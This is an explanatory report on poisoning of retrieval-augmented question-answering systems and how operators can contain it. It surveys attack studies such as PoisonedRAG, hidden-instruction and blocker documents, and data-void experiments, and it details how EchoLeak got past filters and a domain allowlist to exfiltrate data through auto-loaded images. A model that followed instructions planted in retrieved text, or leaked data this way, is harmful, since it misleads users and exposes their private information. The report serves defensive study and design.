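# Containing the harm from poisoned documents in question-answering systems that retrieve text but have no tools

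## How retrieval-based answering works and how a poisoned document does harm

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. Developers use it because a language model on its own has no information from after its training and sometimes invents facts when it lacks information. AI search engines and many customer-support and workplace assistants work this way. Because the answer depends on the fetched documents, anyone who can put text where the system searches may be able to change what it tells users. A poisoned document is one that someone has planted or altered so that fetching it changes the system's answer in the way they want.

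Some RAG systems have tools that let them send email, run code or edit records. A system without tools can only show a reply to a person, so a poisoned document does harm mostly by causing a wrong answer that somebody believes. The reply can also contain a few hidden channels, such as links that carry data out. The open question is whether an operator can keep the harm from wrong answers small when some poisoned documents get through.

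### From a question to an answer

Suppose a customer of an online shoe shop asks the shop's assistant, "How many days do I have to return these?" The shop allows 30. It has already collected documents for the assistant to use: help pages, delivery terms, staff notes and perhaps customers' forum posts. Software cuts each document into passages, because the relevant line would be hard to find in a whole manual. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) used passages of 512 and 768 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Neighbouring passages overlapped by 64 or 100 tokens, so that a statement falling on a boundary would still appear whole in one of them.

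An encoder, which is a neural network trained to compare texts, then turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts on the same subject get vectors that lie close together. When the customer's question comes in, the system encodes it too and scores each passage T against the question Q:

score(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), g(T))

Here f and g are the encoders for questions and passages (they may be the same network), and sim measures how close the two vectors are, such as by the cosine of the angle between them. The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores; k is 5 in most of the experiments below. It puts these passages in a prompt with the question and a fixed instruction to answer from them, and the model answers, "You have 30 days."

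No step here tests whether a passage is true. The score measures how close a passage is to the question's subject, so a passage that gives the return period as 14 days scores about the same as one that gives it as 30. The model might notice a conflict with what it learned in training, but its training covered nothing about this shop. Even when the facts are public, models struggle to tell false statements in the context from real knowledge, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field.

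How poisoned text gets in depends on who can write to the collection. The operator of a private collection controls access to it, so the likely attacker is an employee, a supplier whose files the company imports, or anyone with editing rights on a shared wiki. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *DenialRAG* that even there the operator rarely controls every upstream source. Anyone can publish on the open web, and the operator has no control over a page before the search retrieves it. Wikipedia is a common source for both kinds of system, and outsiders can edit it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) cite in *PoisonedRAG* a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents.

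### Two conditions and four aims

A planted passage does harm only if the retriever fetches it and the model changes its answer because of it. Zou and colleagues called these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and found that passages meeting only one of them rarely worked. The retriever always fetched text that closely matched the question but didn't support any answer, and the model then gave the attacker's answer on 3% of questions. The retriever never fetched text written only to change the model's answer, and the model gave the attacker's answer on 2%. With passages that met both conditions, it did so on 97%.

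The retrieval condition is sometimes easy to meet. False passages written without regard to retrieval still succeeded on 69% of questions in one test collection and on all questions in another, where the retriever picked up nearly every copy. A defender needs to prevent only one of the two conditions to stop the attack.

Attackers want different things from a system like the shop's assistant. The simplest aim is to make it state a false fact, such as 14 days instead of 30. Most experiments study this aim because a short wrong answer is easy to score.

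A slanted opinion is harder to identify because the answer may contain no checkable falsehood. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied planted text that shifts the stance of answers across a whole topic. Such text would make the answers to many differently worded questions about, say, the shop's reliability slightly less favorable.

A poisoned document can also contain a hidden instruction, which the model follows as if the user or operator had given it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It is possible because many such systems "process instructions and data together", according to the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre. Hidden instructions can be very effective, but they look out of place in a help page, which makes them easier to detect than a false fact that reads like any other. Zou and colleagues point to earlier work in which detectors caught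 hidden instructions at a high rate with few false alarms.

The last aim is to make the system decline a question it could have answered. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2025) describes "blocker" documents that do this. This aim matters later in the report because several defences also work by declining to answer.

### What the experiments have measured

*PoisonedRAG* remains the usual reference point. Zou and colleagues first released it in February 2024 and presented it at USENIX Security in August 2025. They took 100 factual questions from each of three standard test sets, then chose a wrong answer and planted five passages for each question. The collections held 2.7 million passages for Natural Questions (built from Google searches), 5.2 million for HotpotQA (whose questions need several documents) and 8.8 million for MS-MARCO (built from Bing searches). The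 attacker could not read the collection or query the model, and in the main version knew nothing about the retriever. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the replies, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO.

Five planted passages among 2.7 million were enough to do harm because the system fetched only five passages, and nearly all of those were planted. The model therefore usually received no clean passages. When Zou and colleagues let the system fetch more than five, the results included clean passages again and the attack succeeded less often.

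Other teams have since run the same attack on other models. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) includes it in RAG Security Bench, which tests 13 attacks and 7 defences on 15 datasets. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compares planting one passage with planting five. Zhurekbay and colleagues allowed the attacker only one short passage.

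| Study | Planted passages per question | Model writing the answer | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | PaLM 2 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 81% | 81% |
| Dahal and Xiong | 5 | Llama-3-8B | 92% | 96% | not tested |
| Dahal and Xiong | 1 | Llama-3-8B | 64% | 60% | not tested |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues | 1 | GPT-5.2 | 55% | 66% | 40% |
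| Zhurekbay and colleagues | 1 | GPT-5.5 | 46% | 46% | 30% |

The results in these rows come from different questions and scoring methods, so small gaps between them mean little. Attack success depends on the model that writes the planted text as well as the model that reads it. When Zhang and colleagues had the stronger GPT-4.1 write the passages instead of GPT-4o-mini, success on Natural Questions rose from 62% to 84% with the same model answering.

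Newer models resist somewhat better. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that the single-passage version of the attack had an average success rate of 54.7% on four cheaper models and 42.8% on four frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. But a rival single-passage attack still averaged 64.7% on the frontier group. The choice of model makes a large difference. Across 15 scenarios in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), success rates ranged from 46.7% with GPT-5.3 to 93.3% with Llama 4. Small open models remain easy targets. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports success rates of about 47% for the original attack on MS-MARCO and 73% to 86% on HotpotQA.

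The most useful result from RAG Security Bench is that poisoning succeeds much less often when the collection contains more passages supporting the correct answer. When Zhang and colleagues added five such passages for each targeted question, the success rate of PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions fell from 62–64% to 11–15%. With 30 extra passages, it fell to 3–5%. The success rate of hidden instructions, which had been 94–97% in the original collection, also fell sharply. The most resilient attack fell from 88% to 50% with five extra passages and to 20% with 30. For most questions, the system had retrieved only one passage with the right answer from the original collection, so a planted passage had little competition.

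Pereira and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave a system a second, clean copy of its collection. The poisoned passage dropped about 1.7 places in the ranking on average, but poisoning the copy as well undid nearly all of the gain.

This is encouraging for well-documented subjects, but the test makes the defence look more effective than it would be in practice. The researchers wrote the supporting passages to match the questions the attacker had chosen, which an operator would not know. Some subjects are also data voids, where little or no reliable text exists and one planted page can dominate what the system retrieves.

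*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 135 works that appeared up to the end of April. Of the 64 papers mainly about attacks, 42 describe attacks that begin with text planted in the collection. Only 4 of the 56 papers mainly about defence intervene at that stage, and two of those identify the culprit after the attack. In 31 of the attack papers, attackers seek broad effects, such as influencing the answers to questions they cannot predict. Only two defence papers address such broad threats, and both protect private data rather than the correctness of answers.

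Research covers real deployments even less well. RAG Security Bench uses fixed, curated collections, and Zhang and colleagues left out attacks on systems that cite live web pages, as well as attacks on opinion, whose results depend heavily on the topic. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) say in *Retrieved But Not Reliable* that their survey may not fully cover some areas, including web search. They add that many attacks assume inside access to the retriever or the model, and that text tuned to make an attack more effective can read unnaturally.

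The percentages above apply only to questions that an attacker has targeted, and only once the planted text is in the collection. The share of all answers that go wrong could be far lower.

### Preventing, containing and measuring

Prevention means keeping poisoned text out of the collection, or at least out of what the system fetches. Containment assumes that prevention will sometimes fail, and means keeping the damage within a stated limit even when some poisoned documents reach the model. For example, the limit might be that the system gives the attacker's answer to no more than 5 in 100 targeted questions. Without such a number, it is hard to test the claim that a system contains the harm.

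*Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers to reduce "the risk and the impact" of hidden instructions instead of hoping for a fix. The Record, a news site, quotes its author's judgement that such attacks "will remain a residual risk". Planning for defences to fail seems at least as justified for false facts, which contain no command for a filter to detect.

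An operator can contain harm in two broad ways. Flagging marks a document or an answer as suspect, for the system, the model or the user. Restriction removes a document, an output channel or an ability from use. Residual harm is the harm still expected after both.

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives or endorses the attacker's answer. Many studies count any reply containing the attacker's answer as a success, even if the reply mentions it only to reject it. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA and no defence, Dahal and Xiong found the attacker's answer in 60 of 100 replies, but a second model acting as judge classified only 35 as endorsing it and another 9 as uncertain. Without poisoning, the attacker's answer still appeared in 17 of 100 replies.

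String matching has been more reliable elsewhere. Zou and colleagues got similar figures for GPT-4 when they counted by hand (92%) and by string matching (97%). The gap probably widens when the system retrieves unpoisoned passages along with the planted one, since the reply can then discuss both answers.

A reply can avoid the attacker's answer and still fail to answer the question. Pereira and colleagues distinguish between correct answers, manipulated answers and abstentions, which include both declining to answer and saying that the evidence is insufficient or in conflict. In RAG Security Bench, under the original attack on Natural Questions, 27% of answers were correct, 62% were what the attacker wanted, and 11% were neither. A defence that turned every manipulated answer into an abstention would reduce the attack success rate to zero without increasing the number of correct answers.

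Two further measures describe a screen, meaning any filter that inspects documents before the model reads them. Its miss rate is the share of poisoned documents it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean documents it wrongly flags or blocks. Most screens give each document a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. The operating point is the threshold used in practice, together with the two rates that result. Dahal and Xiong, for example, used detectors that judge the whole fetched set at once, and tuned them so that about 1% of clean questions would set them off. A miss rate is of little use to an operator without the false-positive rate, because a screen can avoid all misses by blocking every document.

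All of these trade-offs are harder in a system without tools. If an assistant can also send email, its operator can remove that ability and keep the useful part, the summary of the inbox. A system that only answers questions has no such ability to remove. Its answers deliver both the value and the harm, so every restriction on the harm also makes the service less useful. Blocking all replies, for example, would contain the harm completely but end the service.

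The operator also cannot simply train the model to distrust what it reads. Zhurekbay and colleagues observe that a planted passage can override a model's own knowledge because the model defers to retrieved text, and that this same deference lets it use information newer than its training data. To answer the shoe shop's customer, the model has to take "30 days" from a page that was not in its training data. If the shop did cut the period to 14 days next month, the genuine notice could read exactly like a forged one.

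## What a system without tools can still do, and what to restrict

An operator who promises a limit on the harm from poisoned documents needs a list of everything a reply can affect. Even in a system without tools, a reply can mislead its reader, contain a link, make the reader's browser load an image, end up in another program, or reveal a passage that the asker had no right to see. Fixed rules in ordinary software can block or limit most of these effects, even when a poisoned document has misled the model completely, but they do much less about false text.

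### Harms that need a tool

The text a language model produces can move money or delete a file only if a developer has written software that reads it as a command and has permission to carry it out. Suppose a poisoned page makes the shoe shop's assistant reply, "I have refunded your order and closed your account." Without such software, the order and the account stay as they were, but the customer has read a false sentence. Sending messages and running code also need software that the system doesn't have.

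This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so a cleverer attack can't weaken it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the British guidance mentioned earlier, David C says the worst case for a system with tools is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them. Without tools, the worst case includes no actions. He advises developers to rely more on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits the system whatever the model writes. Leaving out the tools is the simplest of these safeguards.

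Having no tools removes harms that increasingly worry security practitioners. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the main risks of applications built on language models. "Excessive agency", its term for damaging actions that follow from a model's output, rose from sixth place to third in the August 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP advises giving models fewer tools, with narrower functions and permissions.

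An operator should check that the system has no tools, starting with the retriever. If the model can choose which web pages to open, the retriever is a tool, because a request to a page can carry data to whoever runs it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists attacks in which a model sends a user's data to an attacker's web address this way. The system should therefore search only with the user's own question and open no address that comes from the model or a document. This restriction makes the system worse at questions that need several searches, each building on the last. To test the restriction, the operator can put harmless addresses in test documents and check that the system never contacts them.

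Even in a system without tools, hidden instructions can also waste time or block a reply. NIST describes some that give the model a long task before it answers and others that leave the output empty. Limits on time and length reduce the wasted time, but they also cut off some long legitimate answers, and the user still doesn't get the blocked reply.

### How EchoLeak turned a reply into a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their emails and files. It could not send email on its own, but an outsider could still have used it to steal a company's data (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported the flaw privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711.

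The attack began with an email containing hidden instructions, which Microsoft's filter for such instructions missed. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, the system retrieved that email along with internal documents. The model followed the instructions and put sensitive details from those documents into a web address in its reply. Another filter removed outside links from replies, but it missed links written in one particular format.

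Up to this point, the employee would still have had to click. But the interface loaded images automatically, and requesting an image sends its full address to a server. If the address contained the stolen details, they left the company as soon as the reply appeared. The interface restricted images to approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request. It passed the data on, and the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

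The model only wrote text, and the interface made the outgoing request, so an inventory of only the model's abilities would have missed the leak. Two of the three failed defences were designed to detect bad content, but it came in a form they didn't recognise. The third, a fixed list of approved domains, had a gap. If the interface had loaded no images, the automatic leak would have failed whatever the email contained, though the employee might still have clicked a link.

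Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while NIST's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Both recorded that the attack needed no action by the user (GCVE, 2025). Nobody is known to have used it against a real company. Microsoft's notice listed the flaw as not exploited and fully mitigated, with nothing for users to do (reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that the channel exists, but we can't infer much from it about how often attackers use such channels.

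Its official classification has also changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, classifies it as command injection. Microsoft's current record uses a broader category, the failure to neutralise special elements in output that a downstream component uses. This fits better because the damage depended on what the interface did with the reply.

Similar flaws came before and after. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024, in which a reply included a link containing data from the user's inbox, encoded as invisible characters. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. More recently, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes another injection flaw that let an outsider obtain information through Copilot, and its *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*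 covers another disclosure flaw. Fixing one route evidently doesn't close the others, which is a reason to remove a channel entirely if users can do without it.

### Links, contact details and images

A link can take a reader to a fake login page or a fraudulent seller, and its address can leak data when the reader clicks. NIST describes a demonstration in which hidden instructions made a chatbot coax users into revealing their names and then pass the names on, for example by suggesting a link to visit.

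The strictest restriction is to show replies as plain text, with no clickable links. Amazon fixed a leak in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links, according to *Trust No AI*. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user and to encode its output, so that the browser displays special characters instead of acting on them. Without links, readers can't open a source with one click, which may make them less likely to check it, but replies can still show the address as text to copy.

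A less restrictive design lets the operator's software add the links. The software has a record of which documents it fetched, so it can list their stored addresses beneath the reply and remove any address that the model wrote. An address that existed before the question was asked can't contain data from the answer. This works well for the shop's own help pages. In a system that searches the open web, the poisoned page may be among the sources listed, and the link would take the reader to it.

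If the model must write links itself, the operator can limit them to approved destinations. EchoLeak shows that approving a whole domain is risky, because any service there that forwards requests undoes the restriction. Approving complete addresses is safer, but somebody has to update the list whenever pages move. To test the restriction, the operator can have the model produce links to a harmless outside address in every format the interface accepts and check whether any remain clickable. The operator should also check whether approved services can forward requests.

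Phone numbers and payment details are harder to restrict because they work as plain text. A customer who reads a false number for the shop's refund line can dial it, and one who reads false bank details can send money, so the system can cause a loss without a payment tool. The operator can keep its real contact and payment details in a separate record that only a few employees may edit, and have software insert them into replies. The same software can remove any other number that looks like a phone or account number, though this will also remove some legitimate details, such as a courier's phone number. The operator can test the software by planting false details, written in several styles, in test documents and counting how many reach the screen.

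Images and link previews are more dangerous than links because they can load without a click. It is safest if the interface loads nothing automatically from an address in a reply, although users then won't see charts and photos from outside sites. The shop could still display its own product pictures if its software chose them by product number and loaded them from the shop's own storage.

A rule that works in the browser may fail in the phone app or in a chat program that builds its own previews. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to include previews and web-page rendering in their security tests. This means opening replies that contain test images and links in every program where users read them, and recording all outgoing requests, because a successful leak may look like a broken image on the screen. These tests can still miss leaks, since a reader may paste the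 reply into another program that loads previews.

### Passages the asker has no right to see

A workplace assistant may search salary files, legal advice and customer records along with ordinary manuals. Xu and colleagues class 16 of their 64 attack papers as mainly about extracting private knowledge from a collection. Some attackers in these papers simply ask many questions and piece the contents together from the replies.

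Telling the model to keep a passage secret is a weak defence, since a planted instruction or a clever question may override it. The reliable place to control access is retrieval, where software checks whether the user may open the source document before adding a passage from it to the prompt. If the user may not, the software drops the passage, so that reply can't leak it in any form.

The check has drawbacks. Every passage needs a current record of who may read its document, so a change of permissions must reach the search index quickly. Two colleagues may get different answers to the same question. The check also rules out using what Xu and colleagues call protected knowledge, which may support an answer but must not be revealed beyond what a policy permits. For example, the shop couldn't let the assistant use confidential supplier prices to tell a customer whether a discount is possible.

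To test the access check, the operator can put a unique phrase in a document that only one account may open, then ask about it in many ways from another account. The operator should also remove someone's access to a document and measure how long the system keeps using it to answer that person. Cached replies need the same tests, because an answer stored for a user with access can be shown to a user without it.

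Access checks of this kind would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was entitled to read the internal files and the outsider's email got into the same prompt. David C reports a stricter rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. In a system without tools, the privilege that matters is reading, so while the assistant has an outsider's email in its prompt, it should read only what that outsider could read. Reddy and Gujral likewise recommend never placing external emails directly alongside a user's internal documents in a prompt.

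Such a rule would have removed the root cause of the EchoLeak attack, but it would also block many useful questions. An employee could no longer ask how a supplier's offer compares with the internal budget, because the answer needs both. The Record quotes the rule's author as acknowledging that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A public help assistant would lose almost nothing, since all its documents are already public.

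### Memory, saved answers and other programs

A wrong answer normally affects one conversation, but it can affect later ones if the system stores part of what it reads or writes. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that plant records in a system's memory and so change what it retrieves in later sessions.

The system can start every conversation with an empty memory, so that deleting a poisoned document also ends its influence on new conversations. Earlier replies can still influence later ones within the same conversation. This restriction also means that users have to repeat their preferences and can't resume an earlier discussion. A compromise is to store only settings the user enters in a form, such as language and shoe size, and nothing the model wrote. To test the restriction, the operator lets the system answer from a planted document, deletes the document, and asks again in a new session.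 If the false answer returns, some memory or cache has kept it.

Some organisations may want to add good answers to the collection for reuse. A false answer added this way could look like a separate source confirming the poisoned page, and it would remain after that page was deleted. The operator can prevent this by excluding generated answers from the index. Employees lose a quick way to build a help library, but they can still write a new page after checking the facts. To test the rule, the operator searches the collection some days later for an unusual phrase from a test reply. This also shows whether employees have been pasting replies into the shared wiki, which the rule alone can't prevent.

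A program that uses the model's reply can reintroduce harms that the lack of tools had prevented. OWASP gives examples in which software runs a model's output as a database query, uses it to choose a file, or inserts it into an email template. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre rates drafting text for human review as safer than anything that automatically executes, changes systems or sends messages. It advises organisations never to execute a model's output automatically and to require human approval for high-risk actions.

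The simplest restriction is to let no program act on replies. If a program must act on them, it should accept only values in a fixed format, such as a whole number of days. This blocks commands but not false facts. If the shop's refund software took the return period from the assistant, a false value of 14 days would pass the format check just as the correct 30 would, and the software would refuse valid returns. The program should instead take such values from the original record, which requires building a separate connection to it. The operator can find programs that act on replies by tracing every place where replies go, including logs and spreadsheets, and sending a harmless marked reply through each.

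### Restricting the sources of false text

None of these restrictions ensures that an answer is true. For example, a false return period of 14 days passes all of them if it is in plain text and comes from a document that the asker may read. However, the operator can restrict which documents the system may use to answer which questions.

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, works out such a scheme for US government services. Each document gets a trust value τ according to its source: 1.0 for federal law and regulations, 0.8 for agency publications, 0.6 for audit reports and memos between agencies, 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unsigned material. The retriever then multiplies the usual similarity score by this value:

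score′(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), g(T)) × τ(T)^α

The exponent α sets how much trust affects the score. Trust has no effect at α = 0, and Patil's experiments used α = 1. With α = 1, a public comment with a similarity of 0.9 to the question scores 0.27, while an agency page with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.40 and ranks higher. An attacker who can only submit comments would find it hard to outrank a relevant official page.

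Ranking alone wouldn't keep the comment out if few better documents existed, so Patil adds minimum ratings. Legal and medical questions need sources rated at least 0.8, financial questions 0.6 and procedural ones 0.3. If the sources are rated below the minimum, the system refuses to answer and directs the person to another service. In less serious cases, it answers with a trust indicator and extra monitoring.

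The shoe shop could apply the same idea by answering questions about returns and payments only from its policy pages. It could still use customers' forum posts to answer questions about whether a shoe runs small, because a wrong answer there does less harm. Under this scheme, some questions go unanswered even though a low-trust document has the right answer. The operator can test the scheme by planting false return periods in forum posts and asking about returns in many wordings, since the software may put an unusually worded question in the wrong category.

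Restricting retrieval to trusted pages fails if someone can edit one of them. Patil identifies insiders who alter existing documents as a basic limit of checks made when documents enter the collection. An operator could limit web search to chosen sites, but many users want web search because it covers everything else.

### Official guidance on limiting the impact

British, American and industry guidance all favour planning for some attacks to succeed. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. NIST says that current defences don't offer full protection and that designers may assume injection is possible. Its examples include using several models with different permissions and letting the model reach untrusted data only through a well-defined interface. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 advice is to assume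 that hidden instructions will eventually get through and to constrain what "outputs are permitted to reach".

David C also recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. These records are especially useful for a system without tools, because it produces no failed tool calls that could reveal an attacker's early attempts. But full logs contain private questions and documents, so access to them also needs to be limited.

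Detailed official checklists are less advanced. NIST is preparing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. In January, NIST (2026) listed a volume on generative AI among its planned publications. In October, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still described the overlay for assistants as a proposed use case. Operators of question-answering systems therefore have to draw up much of the inventory themselves.

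The guidance also concentrates on hidden instructions, although the evidence for their practical importance is mixed. OWASP ranked prompt injection first in 2026 but acknowledged that it wouldn't make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to organisations already working hard to block such attacks. That is plausible, but the low count could also mean that the threat is smaller. Misinformation, a category that includes models' own mistakes as well as poisoning, rose from ninth to seventh, and OWASP counts it among the leading risks by number of incidents. OWASP recommends basing answers on authoritative, current sources. This helps stop the model from inventing things, but it fails when the supposedly authoritative source is the poisoned document.

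The inventory below lists each channel with its main restriction and the harm that can still get through.

| Channel | Restriction | What it leaves over |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and page requests | Search only with the user's question; open no address supplied by the model or a document | Poisoned documents that match the question |
| Slow, empty or blocked replies | Limits on time and length | The lost answer |
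| Links | Plain text, or links that the operator's software adds | Addresses that readers copy; poisoned pages among the listed sources |
| Phone numbers and payment details | Insert them from a protected record; remove others | Details in a form that the software doesn't recognise |
| Images and previews | No automatic loading from addresses in a reply | Previews in other programs where readers paste the reply |
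| Passages from private documents | Check the asker's permissions before retrieval adds a passage to the prompt | Documents with wrong permissions; leaks of what the asker may read |
| Stored memory | Start each conversation with an empty memory | False statements carried along within one conversation |
| Answers saved in the collection | Keep generated answers out of the index | Answers that employees paste in by hand |
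| Programs that read the reply | Let no program act on it, or accept only fixed formats | False values in a valid format, where a program still reads replies |
| False text | Allow only trusted sources for high-stakes questions | False statements in trusted documents, and in any document used for other questions |

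## How often manipulated pages reach users of AI search

An AI search service that draws on the open web can retrieve planted pages, and the risk depends heavily on the question. A single planted page often gets into the answer when people ask about something that hardly anyone has written about, but chatbots usually correct a false news story that journalists have already investigated.

Most of the evidence comes from tests of commercial products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. These products have tools, since they write their own search queries and some can also run code or work with a user's files. This section considers only the answers they wrote from web pages.

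### One planted page on an invented subject

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) at New York University Abu Dhabi ran a controlled test on the live web. They made up 56 false but harmless claims about business, health, law, politics and technology. One was that small aircraft are always red, a claim they tied to the 2026 Singapore Airshow. Another concerned "algorithmic sanctuary zones", an invented name for places without sensors or tracking. After checking that each claim was a data void, meaning that ChatGPT could find little or nothing on it, the researchers published one web page about it. The pages read like ordinary articles and contained no hidden instructions.

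Twenty-five days later, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. Of the 504 replies, 144 cited the planted page, 5 used its content without a link, and 7 only listed it among their sources. Together these make up 31% of the replies. This figure measures exposure rather than attack success, because it includes replies that cited the page but cast doubt on it.

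How often a page appeared in replies depended heavily on where it was hosted. The 20 pages that the researchers put on an established website appeared in 56% of replies, and the 21 on new sites that they had submitted to Google appeared in 29%. The 15 on new sites that search engines had to discover unaided never appeared, and without them the overall rate rises to 42.3%. Excluding new websites would have removed 27 of ChatGPT's 50 exposures but only 9 of Gemini's 56, and it would also have excluded legitimate new sites.

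Claims tied to recent events appeared most often, and conspiracy theories least often. Guerra and colleagues suspect that search engines favour fresh pages and that loaded questions trigger the models' safeguards, but they didn't test either idea. How often individual claims appeared also varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to the risk on any particular subject. A claim that green jackets at an AI summit were coordinated political branding appeared in all nine replies about it, while a page on the same established site about invented "freedom of medical movement rules" appeared in one of nine.

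All of these rates assume that the user asks about the planted claim. The researchers give the example of Ulvexa, an invented children's supplement. A parent who has seen it praised in a forum might ask whether it is safe, and would then be at risk. The experiment didn't cover a parent who asks which supplements are safe in general. On the other hand, the researchers used only one page per claim, and several pages that seemed to confirm each other might have produced higher rates.

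### What a sceptical question changes

Guerra and colleagues also checked the 149 replies that cited or used planted content for signs of doubt, such as a remark that nobody had confirmed the claim. Only 40 of the replies (26.8%) showed any. The table combines their counts for the three models.

| Tone of the question | Planted page appeared | Replies expressing doubt, among those that cited or used it | All replies that cited or used it without doubt |
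|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31% | 16% | 25% |
| Excited | 34% | 25% | 24% |
| Sceptical | 28% | 41% | 15% |

Asking a sceptical question did little to keep the planted page out of the reply. The difference in the first column could be due to chance, and statistical tests by Guerra and colleagues ruled out an effect as large as halving the odds. Sceptical questions did make replies express doubt more often, and that result is unlikely to be chance, but the researchers call the benefit weak. In the last column, 15% of replies to sceptical questions still repeated the planted content without doubt, compared with 25% for neutral questions, and an expression of doubt protects only the readers who heed it.

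The models also differed, though the numbers are small. ChatGPT's answers to sceptical questions expressed doubt in 7 of 13 cases, and Gemini's in 5 of 17. Only 1 of Gemini's 18 answers to neutral questions expressed doubt.

Users who had absorbed more of the false story would have seen the planted page more often. The page appeared in 31% of replies to neutral questions, and in 39% when the researchers added two phrases from the page to each question. When they instead asked the model to look for newer discussions, it appeared in 34%. Somebody promoting a false claim could therefore get a planted page into more replies by teaching people which words to search for.

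### An invented hot-dog contest

In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a Scientific American interview, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain describes a page he wrote on his own website in February 2026 about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact.

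Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* describes Google's record of search interest in the false ranking's subject as a flat line, so hardly anyone had looked for this information before. That made answers on the subject easy to manipulate, but it also means few people would have come across the false ranking by accident.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with a page about a later contest in Paris, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. By then, the BBC and several blogs had written about his claim, and Germain thinks this coverage was probably the main reason she failed. If so, the BBC's article helped keep the false claim in place even though it described the claim as untrue.

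Nobody counted how many questions produced the false ranking, so the episode shows that the method can work but not how often. Germain says companies use the method for more serious subjects, including medical products and retirement accounts. He also recalls a study of questions about the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own page that ranked the company first. Such pages are closer to the slanted opinions described earlier than to a wrong return period.

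### False stories that journalists had checked

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, from August 2026, reports much better results. NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote two questions, a neutral one about whether the event had happened and one that assumed it had. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

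In mid-July, they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR counted a reply as a debunk if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. It rated a reply that did none of these a complete failure, and anything in between muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise about the monastery.

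NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. This test was lenient, because a page could pass with one good link that nobody would have clicked. Even so, the chatbots had a lower rate of complete failure than the search engines.

The AI summaries that search engines place above their results did worse than the ordinary links. They debunked the stories in most cases, but they failed completely more often than the links did. Google's summaries were right most of the time, Bing's were wrong most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its poor result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

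A Google spokesperson objected to the method, saying that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that such queries are "rare" and don't represent normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. The point about context is a reasonable objection to counting muddled replies as failures. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with search links, which used only complete failures, defined as responses with no accurate analysis of the claim. Google is probably right that the questions are rare, and the same is true of the questions about invented subjects in the Abu Dhabi experiment, so neither test can measure the share of all searches that go wrong.

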